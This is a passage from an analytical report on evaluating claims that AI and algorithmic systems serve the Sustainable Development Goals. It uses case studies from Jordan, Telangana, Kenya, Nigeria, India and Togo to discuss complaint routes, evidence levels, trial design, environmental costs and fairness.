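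Because World Bank loans helped pay for Takaful, people in her position could in principle approach the Inspection Panel. They would have to argue that the Bank had broken its own policies, not just prove that the rule is unfair. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking families and instead pay benefits to everyone in broad groups, such as children and old people. This would remove many disputes about who is poorest, but the government would have to find more money.

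The agency defended Takaful by saying that its indicators measure several kinds of poverty and that most of them can't exclude a family on their own. It automatically rejects owners of cars less than five years old and owners of businesses worth at least 3,000 dinars, but about a quarter of recipients own a car. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most cost-effective programmes against poverty. Both points may be right, but a family that the agency wrongly rejected would still need a way to get that decision corrected.

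Complaints did lead to one general change. The agency stopped using an algorithm to set the size of each payment after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. Payments now depend on family size and circumstances such as disability and old age. This is good evidence that the agency learned from complaints, because the change affected every recipient. The Bank also said that the agency was looking for ways to warn people before their payments stopped.

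Jordan has since passed a data protection law, in 2023, which gives people a right to correct their personal data. That right could help the man with the car, but not the woman with the Syrian husband. The ranking seems to have remained in use, since the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2024) still described Takaful as an automated, targeted programme in February 2024.

In the replies that Human Rights Watch summarises, neither the agency nor the Bank presented Takaful as an SDG project. The Bank did describe it as a step towards social protection for everyone, which closely matches the promise countries make under target 1.3 to provide social protection systems for all. But the Bank based its answer on the programme's results, not on the goals.

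### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare, including cards that entitle poor families to cheap food. Families with a four-wheeled vehicle, for example, do not qualify. The system combines records from as many as 30 government databases. The same name may have several spellings, so the system can't rely on exact matches.

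Amnesty International (2024) explains the technique, known as entity resolution. The software cleans the records and groups possible matches so that it doesn't have to compare every pair. It then scores how similar two records are and links those that seem to describe the same person. If it accepts looser matches, it will identify more of the families who own cars, but also assign more cars to the wrong families.

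One of those families was Bismillah Bee's. The software wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The authorities cancelled her card in 2016 and took until 2021 to reject her application to renew it, citing the car. She traced the car's real owner with help from a local charity. Officials accepted that the system had made a mistake but then refused her again, saying her family earned too much, which she disputed.

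Her case got through most of the steps in the table and still got her no food. It also shows why the burden of proof matters. The state had the vehicle records and the software, but she, a widow who peeled garlic for a living, had to prove that the car belonged to someone else. Officials could overrule the system only if they supplied reasons and evidence, so agreeing with it was easier.

The state defends Samagra Vedika as more transparent than the old method, in which officials used their own discretion and some were corrupt. That is a fair reason to want a check on officials, but SQ Masood, the activist who took the cancellations to court, said that people could once get answers from local officials, who now "just don't know". The state also refused to release the software's code, saying that Posidex Technologies, the company that built it, had rights over it. Amnesty International tried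 to audit the software but had to stop because it couldn't get access. The researcher David Nolan argued in Amnesty's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) that buying systems from private companies helps both the builders and the officials escape accountability.

From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards without notice. The state's High Court dismissed Masood's challenge, but in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered officials to check all of the roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards through field visits. *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) reported that the judges told the state it was dealing with people who depended on public food supplies. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported that the court also told officials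 to respond quickly to any card holder who complained.

The state received 491,899 applications for a fresh check. By July 2022, the latest month for which figures were public when the Pulitzer Center published its investigation, officials had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. If they had approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 families in total would have got their cards back.

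The 7.5% is a share of the processed applications, not of all the cancelled cards, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. Families with strong cases were probably more likely to apply, which would make the figure too high for cancelled cards as a whole. But about three-quarters of the cancelled cards had no application, and some of those families may never have heard about the check or may have given up. Officials may also have repeated old mistakes when they rejected people. The software may not have caused every wrongful cancellation, since the state did not introduce it for food cards until 2016.

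The government has said that it links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases and has corrected most of these errors. The 7.5% figure measures something different, so it doesn't disprove this claim. Even so, a 5% error rate across 1.9 million cards would affect 95,000 families. Field checks on a random sample of all the cancelled cards would answer the question far better than either figure.

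Winning in court did not restore the food immediately. The Reporters' Collective reports in *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* that the High Court found two women eligible in November 2023, but they had to wait until the state issued new cards. While they waited, a count of successful cases would have included both women even though neither family was receiving the food.

Telangana's government and Posidex promoted the system as a way to save money and catch people who did not qualify. They did not rely on the SDGs in the statements the Pulitzer Center reports, although cheap food for poor families serves Goal 2, on hunger.

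In January 2024 the state was using the same system to vet applications for new food cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). It began issuing the cards a year later. Families who had lost their old cards through a false match could finally apply again, but unless officials had corrected the match, the car wrongly matched to them could still count against them.

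## Judging evidence of measured outcomes

A complaints procedure shows how a project treats the people it fails, but most SDG claims are about helping people. To support such a claim, a developer needs evidence that those people's lives improved and that the system was the reason. Many developers instead offer evidence that is easier to collect, such as a model's score on a medical exam or an app's download count.

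### Four levels of evidence

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sorts evidence about generative AI, which produces text or images, into four levels. The Center, a think tank that studies poverty and aid, brought together 30 experts to agree on the levels. The table applies them to a hypothetical system that reminds parents about their children's vaccinations and answers their questions.

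| Level | Question | Evidence for the vaccination system | SDG claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI perform as intended? | Nurses judge 95% of its answers correct | It gives sound advice on a subject under Goal 3 (health) |
| Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | Most families open its messages every month | It reaches people whom Goal 3 should help |
| User | Do people think or act differently? | More parents know the dates and book appointments | It encourages behaviour that should advance Goal 3 |
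| Impact | Do lives improve? | More children get their vaccines than would have without it | It advances Goal 3 in this area |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next, as with the steps in the pregnancy chatbot's theory of change. Parents may ignore accurate messages, or travel to a clinic that has run out of vaccine.

The first level is the cheapest to test. The playbook's minimum is for a team to write 30 to 50 typical exchanges with ideal answers and score the system against them, including at least one measure of safety. Researchers can run larger tests. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Doctors rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Such a test can catch dangerous advice before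 any patient receives it. But a written case supplies the relevant facts, while a worried mother may leave out an important symptom.

A project that has reached only the first level hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from J-PAL, a research network known for its trials of anti-poverty programmes, recommends that funders match their demands to a product's stage and avoid asking for impact studies too early. The problem arises when a developer uses first-level evidence to support a fourth-level claim.

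Decades of research have shown that vaccines prevent disease, so vaccination can stand in for better health, even though it is something parents do and might seem to belong to the third level. A developer who measures some other behaviour, such as how often patients read health advice, has to show separately that the behaviour improves health.

### Why 1,200 more vaccinated families may mean only 300

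Suppose the invented system serves an area with 10,000 families. Over two years, the share of families whose children have all their vaccines rises from 60% to 72%, and the company announces that it has protected 1,200 more families.

In similar areas without the system, the share rises from 61% to 70% over the same two years, perhaps because the government hired more nurses. The area with the system would probably have gained those 9 points anyway. The company can credit its system with the remaining 3 points, or 300 families.

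The 9 points are an estimate of the counterfactual, which nobody can observe because the same families can't both have the system and go without it. Researchers call this method "difference in differences". Comparing only the final rates, 72% and 70%, would credit the system with only 200 families, because it leaves out that the served area started a point behind.

The figure of 300 assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without the system. A reader can check this assumption against earlier years. If the served area had already gained a point on the others in the two years before the system arrived, it might have gained another point anyway, and the company could claim only 200 families.

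Chance could also affect the result. If the company surveyed 1,000 families in each group at the start and another 1,000 at the end, random variation alone could move the result by about 6 points in either direction, so the company couldn't tell a 3-point gain from none. With records for 10,000 families in each group, the margin would shrink to about 2 points. Even then, a nurses' strike in one area could distort the comparison, so comparing several areas on each side is better.

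A randomised trial avoids much of this trouble by using a lottery to decide who gets the system. Any other differences between the two groups are then due to chance, including differences in things nobody thought to measure. If neighbours are likely to share the messages, researchers can assign whole villages by lottery instead of individual families. They should also choose the main outcome in advance, or a company could measure 20 things and report only the one that improved.

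When a lottery isn't possible, for example because a government has already introduced a system everywhere, comparison areas are a reasonable substitute if the company chose them before it saw the results. The national vaccination rate is unsuitable because a single local product hardly affects it.

The comparison can also be with another service, as with the pregnancy chatbot and plain text reminders. If the other areas already had a nurse who phoned parents, the 3 points would measure how much better the AI did than the nurse.

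### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool at several of these levels. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must look at a red alert before they continue, but they can ignore its advice.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

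The model achieved much less until clinicians acted on its advice. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then coached its staff, showed them how they compared with colleagues and fixed technical delays. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily have been chance. The later result is therefore evidence for the tool combined with coaching, and another clinic that installed only the software might see little benefit.

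OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and employed some of the authors. The blind ratings offer some protection against bias, but the doctors rated written records without seeing the patients. Because the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the apparent drop in errors may reflect better notes rather than better care. Doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with agreement scores between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect.

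The patients reported little difference. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That gap could have been due to chance, and about 60% of the patients had no outcome recorded. Even so, the fall in errors became the headline. Devex, a global development news site, recalled that Time magazine ran the story and the development community took notice.

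### A larger test of whether patients got better

In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was a measure of patients' health, "treatment failure" within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the clinical outcomes, and did not know which clinicians had the tool when judging treatment failures.

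Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helped patients get better.

The trial didn't show that the tool was useless either. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting modest changes in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would have required more than 100,000 patients.

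The tool again improved the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians who had it were more likely to write down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000. They therefore did not fully act on much of the good advice, which may be one reason better records did not lead to clearly better health.

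Several features of the trial might have hidden a benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than staff at a typical public clinic. Clinicians in the same building could share what they had learned, and 14 days may be too short for some mistakes to show. These are good reasons for another trial, but a developer can't claim a benefit just because a study might have missed one.

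WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a clinician named Njeri heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and says she would have missed the defect "on any other day". She may well be right, and that would matter far more to the family than any average. But nobody can repeat the visit without the tool, and we can't tell from one story how often it helps or misleads other clinicians. On the present evidence, Penda can say that AI Consult improves clinical records and probably reduces errors, but not yet that patients recover more often.

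### An AI tutor in Nigeria and a harmful one in Türkiye

The World Bank's trial in Benin City, Nigeria, reached the fourth level with a better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an after-school programme that ran at nine public secondary schools in June and July 2024. Pairs of students shared a computer and practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then based on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept the students on task. Of the 1,328 students who signed up, 657 won a place by lottery in twelve 90-minute sessions.

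Students with a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, enough to lift an average student above about 62% of the class. That test also covered AI and digital skills, which the other students had less chance to learn. The gain in English alone was 0.24. Students with a place also scored 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, although it covered the whole year's work. This suggests that they had learned more than how to pass the researchers' test.

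But 36% of students with a place and 50% of those without one never took the final test, so the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the result under more cautious assumptions, and it stayed positive. However, leaving out the largest school cut the gain in total scores from 0.31 to 0.16.

The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from the extra lessons. Students in the programme could attend up to 18 hours of supervised English, while the others got no additional teaching. The researchers doubt that time alone explains the gain, since tutoring in large groups usually has small effects, but they recommend another trial in which some students get a human tutor without the technology. Until someone runs that trial, the evidence supports the claim that the programme as a whole, but not necessarily the chatbot,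 advances Goal 4, on education, in these schools.

The researchers also describe the gain from six weeks of sessions as equal to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that students normally gain only about 0.16 standard deviations in a year, so the comparison reflects the weakness of ordinary schooling as much as the strength of the chatbot. The researchers' prediction that a full year of sessions could bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations is an extrapolation that no trial has tested.

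A chatbot can also harm learning. De Simone and colleagues contrast their result with *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), a study of mathematics classes in Türkiye. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. On a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never used one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. A company that measured only use and practice scores would have reported the ordinary chatbot as a success.

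### When the product changes after the study

The version of GPT-4o tested in the Nairobi trial was a year old when the trial appeared in June 2026. AI developers can replace a model in an afternoon, while a trial takes months to run and longer to publish. Agweyu and colleagues therefore present their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to reason better.

A newer model might help patients more, but that also needs evidence. In Nairobi, clinicians often disregarded good advice, and a more accurate model would not necessarily change that. An update can also do harm, for example if a tutor that used to give hints starts giving answers.

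IDinsight, a research organisation that helped to publish the playbook, proposes a way to keep evidence current as a product changes. A developer first runs a full study to estimate the product's impact. It then compares each change with the existing version in small randomised tests, and repeats the full study once the product, its users or their circumstances have changed enough. The playbook also recommends that teams record which version each person used. If a company cites a trial to support an SDG claim, a reader should therefore ask whether the company still offers the version tested.

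### How much research supports climate claims

Climate claims are often much larger than claims about one clinic or school, and the evidence for them is often thinner. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined prominent claims that AI will help the climate, including some from Google, Microsoft and the International Energy Agency. The review covered 154 claims in eight widely cited sources, according to the Green Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an internet without fossil fuels. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. The rest relied on material such as company reports, news articles, non-profit publications and unpublished research, Euronews (2026) reported.

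One of the best-known claims has spread despite weak evidence. Google said that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5–10% by 2030, about as much as the European Union emits in a year. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had based it on its "experience with clients". Google was still using the figure in policy proposals to the EU in April 2025.

The review also found that most of the claims were about older and narrower forms of AI, such as programs that classify images. Generative AI uses far more power. Joshi cites forecasts from the energy company Schneider Electric in which it consumes six to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. The review found no case in which a consumer chatbot or image generator had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. A company can't use the benefits of a program that spots forest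 fires to excuse the electricity its chatbot uses, because it could build that program without the chatbot.

These results have limits. Campaign groups opposed to fossil fuels backed the review, and its eight prominent sources may not be typical of the whole industry. The review also counted citations rather than testing whether the claims were true. The Green Web Foundation went further and called 74% of the claims "unproven", but both company reports and academic papers can contain sound measurements or poor forecasts.

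The IEA is also more careful than many advertisements. It concluded that savings in the energy sector could far outweigh data centres' emissions if "the right conditions" were in place. This is a forecast, so it doesn't reach the fourth level, however good the model behind it is. To claim progress on Goal 13 (climate), a developer would have to measure emissions where people used the system and estimate what those emissions would have been without it.

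### Counting the costs to other goals

Data centres use electricity and water, which concern Goals 7 and 6, and their emissions affect Goal 13. Goal 8, on decent work, applies to the people who prepare training data. A developer should list each burden, estimate its size, name who bears it and compare it with the burden of the next best way to get the same result. Gallons of water can't be meaningfully subtracted from the number of children vaccinated, so the developer should report these figures side by side instead of combining them into a single score.

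Some of a small project's environmental effects may be tiny. Suppose the vaccination system sends 500,000 AI-written messages a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.000085 gallons of water, about a fifteenth of a teaspoon. At that rate, the messages would use about 43 gallons a year. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, it would equal only about two weeks of an American household's water use.

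Potasznik (2026), in *AI Greenwashing*, calls Altman's figure for water use per question misleading, because 800 million people asking one question a day would use 68,000 gallons. But this multiplication doesn't show that the figure is wrong, and 68,000 gallons is only about what 230 American homes use in a day. A bigger problem is that OpenAI had published no environmental report that outsiders could use to check the figure.

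The rest of the comparison is stronger because it checks companies' promises against their own numbers. Potasznik examined statements by Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta on minerals, energy, water and pollution. In 2020, Microsoft promised that by 2030 it would remove more carbon than it emits, but its emissions had risen 29% by 2023. Google's emissions were 48% higher in 2023 than in 2019, and the company warned that AI could make them harder to reduce. Amazon advertised an e-reader with a battery made from "100% recycled cobalt", though recycled material made up at most 18% of the device.

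Potasznik concludes that all five companies fall short of their reassuring promises, to varying degrees. This is one researcher's judgement of whole companies, so Amazon's emissions, for instance, include those from delivering parcels. Potasznik also cites one source for a 33% rise in Amazon's emissions since 2019 and another for a tripling, without explaining the difference. The comparison is good evidence that a company's green promises need checking, but it can't show how much pollution any particular AI system causes.

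Some of the disagreement about emissions comes from how companies count them. A company can buy certificates for renewable energy produced elsewhere and report lower emissions, even though its data centre takes power from a grid that burns gas. *Measuring Up* (2024), an analysis of five technology companies' sustainability reports, found that the companies measure their progress with their own systems. It cites an estimate that, from 2020 to 2022, emissions from the data centres of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple were about 7.6 times the official figure. A useful report would give emissions both with and without certificates.

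Labour is harder to see, and Potasznik's four categories do not include it. In 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI make ChatGPT safer. A health project that uses a model from such a company may have no contact with the workers who prepared it, but it can ask the supplier what those workers earn, what support they get and where they can complain. It can then publish the answer, or report that the supplier refused to give one.

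### Who lost behind the average

The 300 families credited to the vaccination system are a net figure. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 families have a phone and 4,000 do not. Compared with similar families elsewhere, vaccination might rise by 8 points among those with phones, a gain of 480 families. It might fall by 4.5 points among those without, a loss of 180, because the clinic relied on the messages and stopped sending a nurse to people's homes. The average would still be a gain of 3 points.

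Phone owners are probably richer, so the system would have widened the gap that governments promised to close when they pledged to leave no one behind. The company could find this out only by measuring outcomes in families without phones. It might then keep the messages and bring back the nurse.

In Nigeria, students at every level benefited from the AI tutor, but those from better-off homes and those with higher earlier marks gained more. For some of the poorer students, using the tutor was one of their first experiences with a computer. The programme could therefore raise the average, as Goal 4 requires, and still make education less equal, which the same goal is meant to prevent.

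Results for subgroups need caution because they rest on fewer people. Girls appeared to gain more than boys in the Nigerian trial, but the sample included a girls-only school that had done worse than the others before the trial, so the difference may have come from the school. The playbook calls for samples large enough to study the groups of interest. A developer should name those groups before the study starts, beginning with the people the system is most likely to miss.

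### Whether anyone could have objected

If the Nairobi trial had found that AI Consult halved treatment failures, that would have been excellent evidence for a claim under Goal 3. But it would not have shown whether a patient could refuse the tool, ask why it had given certain advice or get someone to switch it off.

Readers can learn more about this from how the researchers ran the trial. Patients gave written consent after hearing that an AI tool would assist clinicians. The researchers reported deaths and other serious events to an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of them, and the board could recommend stopping the trial. For the 2025 study, by contrast, an ethics committee accepted Penda's existing general consent form.

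The safety board came close to being a forum in Bovens's sense, but its job was to oversee the trial. In Penda's everyday work, any staff member can report a safety concern, and Penda's own quality team reviews it. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool fell outside its remit. If the tool misleads a clinician next year, the patient will need somebody outside Penda who can demand an explanation and order a change. Nobody can tell from a treatment failure rate whether such a person exists.

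## Two projects judged by all the tests

SAHELI chose which mothers in an Indian health programme should get a phone call, and Novissi paid cash to people in Togo during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers studied both closely and published enough detail for an outsider to check claims about them. The SAHELI project ended in 2025, and Novissi's phone-based payments ended in 2021.

Even good records have gaps, and an evaluator should say what kind each one is. In the verdicts below, "absent" means a source shows that something did not exist. "No public evidence found" means published accounts of the project don't show it, though it may exist. "Not checked" means those accounts cover other matters, so the answer has to come from elsewhere. Without these distinctions, an evaluator might accuse a careful charity of having no complaints procedure when the charity had just never written about one.

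### What ARMMAN's founder claimed

In June 2025 Aparna Hegde, the founder of the Indian charity ARMMAN, said in Google's blog post *Making every call count* that the charity's work with AI was "pushing us closer to our Sustainable Development Goals". In Business Today's *How AI is revolutionising maternal health* (2025), she spoke about India's national goals for maternal and child deaths, and the journalist added the reference to the SDGs.

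ARMMAN runs the programme, so readers can fairly hold it to the claim. Google helped build and fund the system and published the statement, so it shares some responsibility. But no outside funder or database assigned the goal.

The SDGs were not prominent when the project began. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), an early paper from the project, cited the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's previous set, which had expired in 2015. By 2025, the project's researchers were citing SDG target 3.1, on maternal deaths, as background to their work. Hegde's statement names a country and a broad aim, but doesn't specify the size of the change, a comparison or a date.

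The statement does not give mothers a right to anything. A Google.org grant supported a more specific aim, which ARMMAN (2021) announced as reaching 300,000 women and children that year. That target counts the people reached but does not measure whether they benefited.

### How SAHELI ranked mothers

ARMMAN's mMitra programme sends free recorded health messages to women's phones during pregnancy and for a year after the birth. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many lose interest, and about 22% drop out within three months. A call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but ARMMAN has far too few staff to call everyone. SAHELI gave the staff a weekly list of women to call.

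The system counts a woman as "engaging" in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It estimates her chance of engaging next week with and without a call, both if she is engaging now and if she isn't. No woman receives enough calls for staff to learn these four probabilities from her data alone, so the first version sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups with similar listening patterns. It then used registration details, such as age, education and income, to predict which group a new participant would belong to.

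SAHELI turns the probabilities into a score called the Whittle index. If ARMMAN earned a reward for every week it did not call a woman, her index would be the smallest reward that made not calling her as good as calling her.

Suppose two women have stopped listening. A call would raise the first woman's chance of returning from 60% to 65%, and the second's from 10% to 40%. If we look only one week ahead and count a week of listening as 1, the index would be 0.05 for the first and 0.30 for the second, so the health worker would call the second.

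The real index also counts later weeks, because some women miss occasional messages and come back on their own, while others leave for good. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) simulated a rule that looked only one week ahead. In some populations it did worse than choosing women at random.

This method favours women whom a call is likely to bring back, and they may not be the women in greatest medical need. In the first week of the main trial, SAHELI chose women from only four of the 40 groups, while calling in order of enrolment reached women in 20. A woman whose husband controls the phone might rank low because a call would rarely help her.

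### What the women could decide or contest

ARMMAN had power over the researchers because it could question, reject or stop using their software, and its advice changed the design. The researchers began with a model that made a single prediction of who would drop out, and replaced it after working with ARMMAN's staff. ARMMAN also discouraged repeated calls to a woman whose listening hadn't changed, so the later system called each woman only once.

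The mothers had much less influence. They chose the language and time of their messages, gave written and digital consent to receive messages and calls, and could hang up. In the 2021 trial, the researchers collected no interviews or feedback from them. There is no public evidence that mothers helped to decide whether to use AI or what the ranking should reward.

The women did have a free way to ask for help. A woman could ring ARMMAN and hang up, and a health worker would call her back about her complaint or request. This "missed call" service was open to everyone, so a woman whom SAHELI ranked last could still get a call, which makes a low rank much less harmful than a refusal.

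Few women used the service. In each group that also received calls from ARMMAN, women made fewer than a tenth as many requests as ARMMAN made calls, which works out at no more than about 160 requests from 7,668 women in seven weeks. The women may have had few problems or may not have known about the service. No public evidence found so far shows how many requests were complaints, how ARMMAN answered them or whether a woman could appeal.

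The project also had no visible outside forum. ARMMAN's own ethics board approved the later health study, and the researchers entered it in India's public clinical trials register. Both steps help safeguard research, but neither shows who could overrule ARMMAN if a mother complained about the everyday service.

### More listening, but weaker evidence about health

The main trial began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 women at random into three nearly equal groups. The first group got the usual service. In the second, staff also called about 225 women a week in order of enrolment. In the third, staff called as many women each week, but SAHELI chose whom to call. The callers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

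Listening fell in all three groups. The group without extra calls lost a total of 1,944 weeks of listening compared with its starting level. SAHELI's group lost 622 fewer, a reduction of 32%. The group called in order of enrolment lost only 101 fewer, or 5%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

The 32% compares SAHELI's calls with no extra calls, so it combines the effects of the AI and the health workers. The fairer test of the AI compares SAHELI's group with a group that received the same number of calls in order of enrolment. SAHELI's group lost 28% fewer weeks, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Mate and colleagues call this significant, although researchers usually require one in 20. The benefit was also modest in absolute terms, at about two extra weeks of listening for every five calls.

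*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 9,000 women that tested a new version of the system, trained to make good calling decisions instead of accurate predictions. The new version reduced the decline in listening by 31%. A system built on the original approach reduced it by only 10%, even though staff made about three times as many calls per woman as in 2021. The original result may therefore have been partly luck, or specific to the women who enrolled that spring.

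Listening matters only if it leads to better health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) looked for this link but reached no firm conclusion. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study with 34,453 women who had registered in three successive months. They assigned half the women to a group that could receive calls, and had the algorithm list whom it would have called in the other half. Later, interviewers who did not know which group each woman was in asked women from both groups up to 23 questions.

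In the groups from the first two months, 31% of the women who got a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24% of those who didn't. For iron, the figures were 28% and 23%, a gap that chance could explain. In the third month's group, the researchers found no significant difference on any question. They suggest that these women were already listening more than the rest, so extra calls made less difference. Verma and colleagues' review repeats the good results without mentioning the third group.

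The results also call for caution because only two of more than 20 questions passed the usual test, and about one would be expected to pass by luck. The researchers also kept only the women in the called group who had answered the call, about 77%, but could not remove women from the comparison group who would not have answered. People who answer calls may be more likely to take their pills anyway.

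The other significant result is harder to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues used a question about the baby's birth weight to test the mother's knowledge, but they scored an answer as correct only if the weight was 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more. They would have marked a mother wrong for accurately reporting a lighter baby. About 99% of each group said they knew the weight, so the gap between the groups may reflect heavier babies, or chance, more than better knowledge.

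ARMMAN therefore has evidence that SAHELI's calls kept more women listening. Its evidence that the calls led women to take more supplements is weaker, and no public evidence found so far shows that the AI reduced maternal deaths. SAHELI went into regular use in April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in the summer of 2025. The researchers have since worked on a similar approach to maternal care in Uganda, which will need to be tested separately.

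### What Togo's minister claimed

The statement about Novissi came from Togo's government. In the IMF interview *Technology-Driven Development* (2022), digital minister Cina Lawson said the goals "cannot be achieved without digitalization" and cited Novissi as a reason for her belief in mobile technology and big data. According to Brookings (2021), she had also led a working group on Goal 1, on poverty, with Michael Faye of the cash charity GiveDirectly.

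Lawson's claim is about digital technology in general, so Novissi could have failed completely without disproving it. But she spoke as a minister responsible for the programme, and her government had adopted the goals. Citizens therefore have better grounds to hold Togo's government to the claim than they have with the university researchers who built the model. Those researchers presented their work as a way to improve humanitarian aid.

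The government also took on a duty that did not depend on the SDGs. According to International Budget Partnership's *Closing the COVID Accountability Gap*, a decree on Novissi calls for openness about the use of funds and public access to the fund's records. This could help a journalist or an auditor trace how the money was spent, but a farmer could not use it to find out why the system had turned her down.

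### How Novissi chose people to pay

Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewe, began in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. It first paid informal workers around Lomé, the capital. The government identified them by the occupations listed in its voter register. Women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20.

The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. It worked with GiveDirectly and a team of researchers, who describe the method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

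The team first looked for the poorest places. An existing model had used satellite images to estimate the wealth of each 2.4-kilometre square of land. The researchers averaged these estimates for each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and the government chose the 100 poorest.

Next they ranked people by poverty. In September 2020 interviewers phoned residents of these areas and asked about their possessions and families, which gave a poverty estimate for 8,915 people. The researchers matched the answers to each person's phone records, which included when they called, which towers they used and how much mobile money they moved. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from these records, then used it to score every subscriber on the country's two networks. The government had enough money for 29% of those who registered, so it offered payments to those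 estimated to be the poorest.

The algorithm had selected only about 7% of Novissi's recipients by March 2021. The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) reports that it had prioritised 57,000 people by then, while Innovations for Poverty Action's *Togo’s Novissi Cash Transfer* puts the programme's total at 819,972. Devex's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* gives a later total of 920,000 people and $34 million. That is impressive, but it mainly shows how well Togo could send money to phones.

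### Consent, participation and complaints

The people in the phone survey agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their phone records. Aiken and colleagues report no such consent from the other subscribers, though the model scored millions of phone numbers. The researchers replaced the numbers with codes and restricted access to the data, but acknowledge that outsiders can sometimes identify people from such records.

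Asking everyone for consent would not have been simple. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, interviewed people in rural Togo after the launch. Some wrongly believed that phone companies' records included the content of their calls, and the researchers had to make picture cards to explain what the data contained. If consent had meant ticking a box on a small phone screen, some people would have agreed without knowing what they were accepting.

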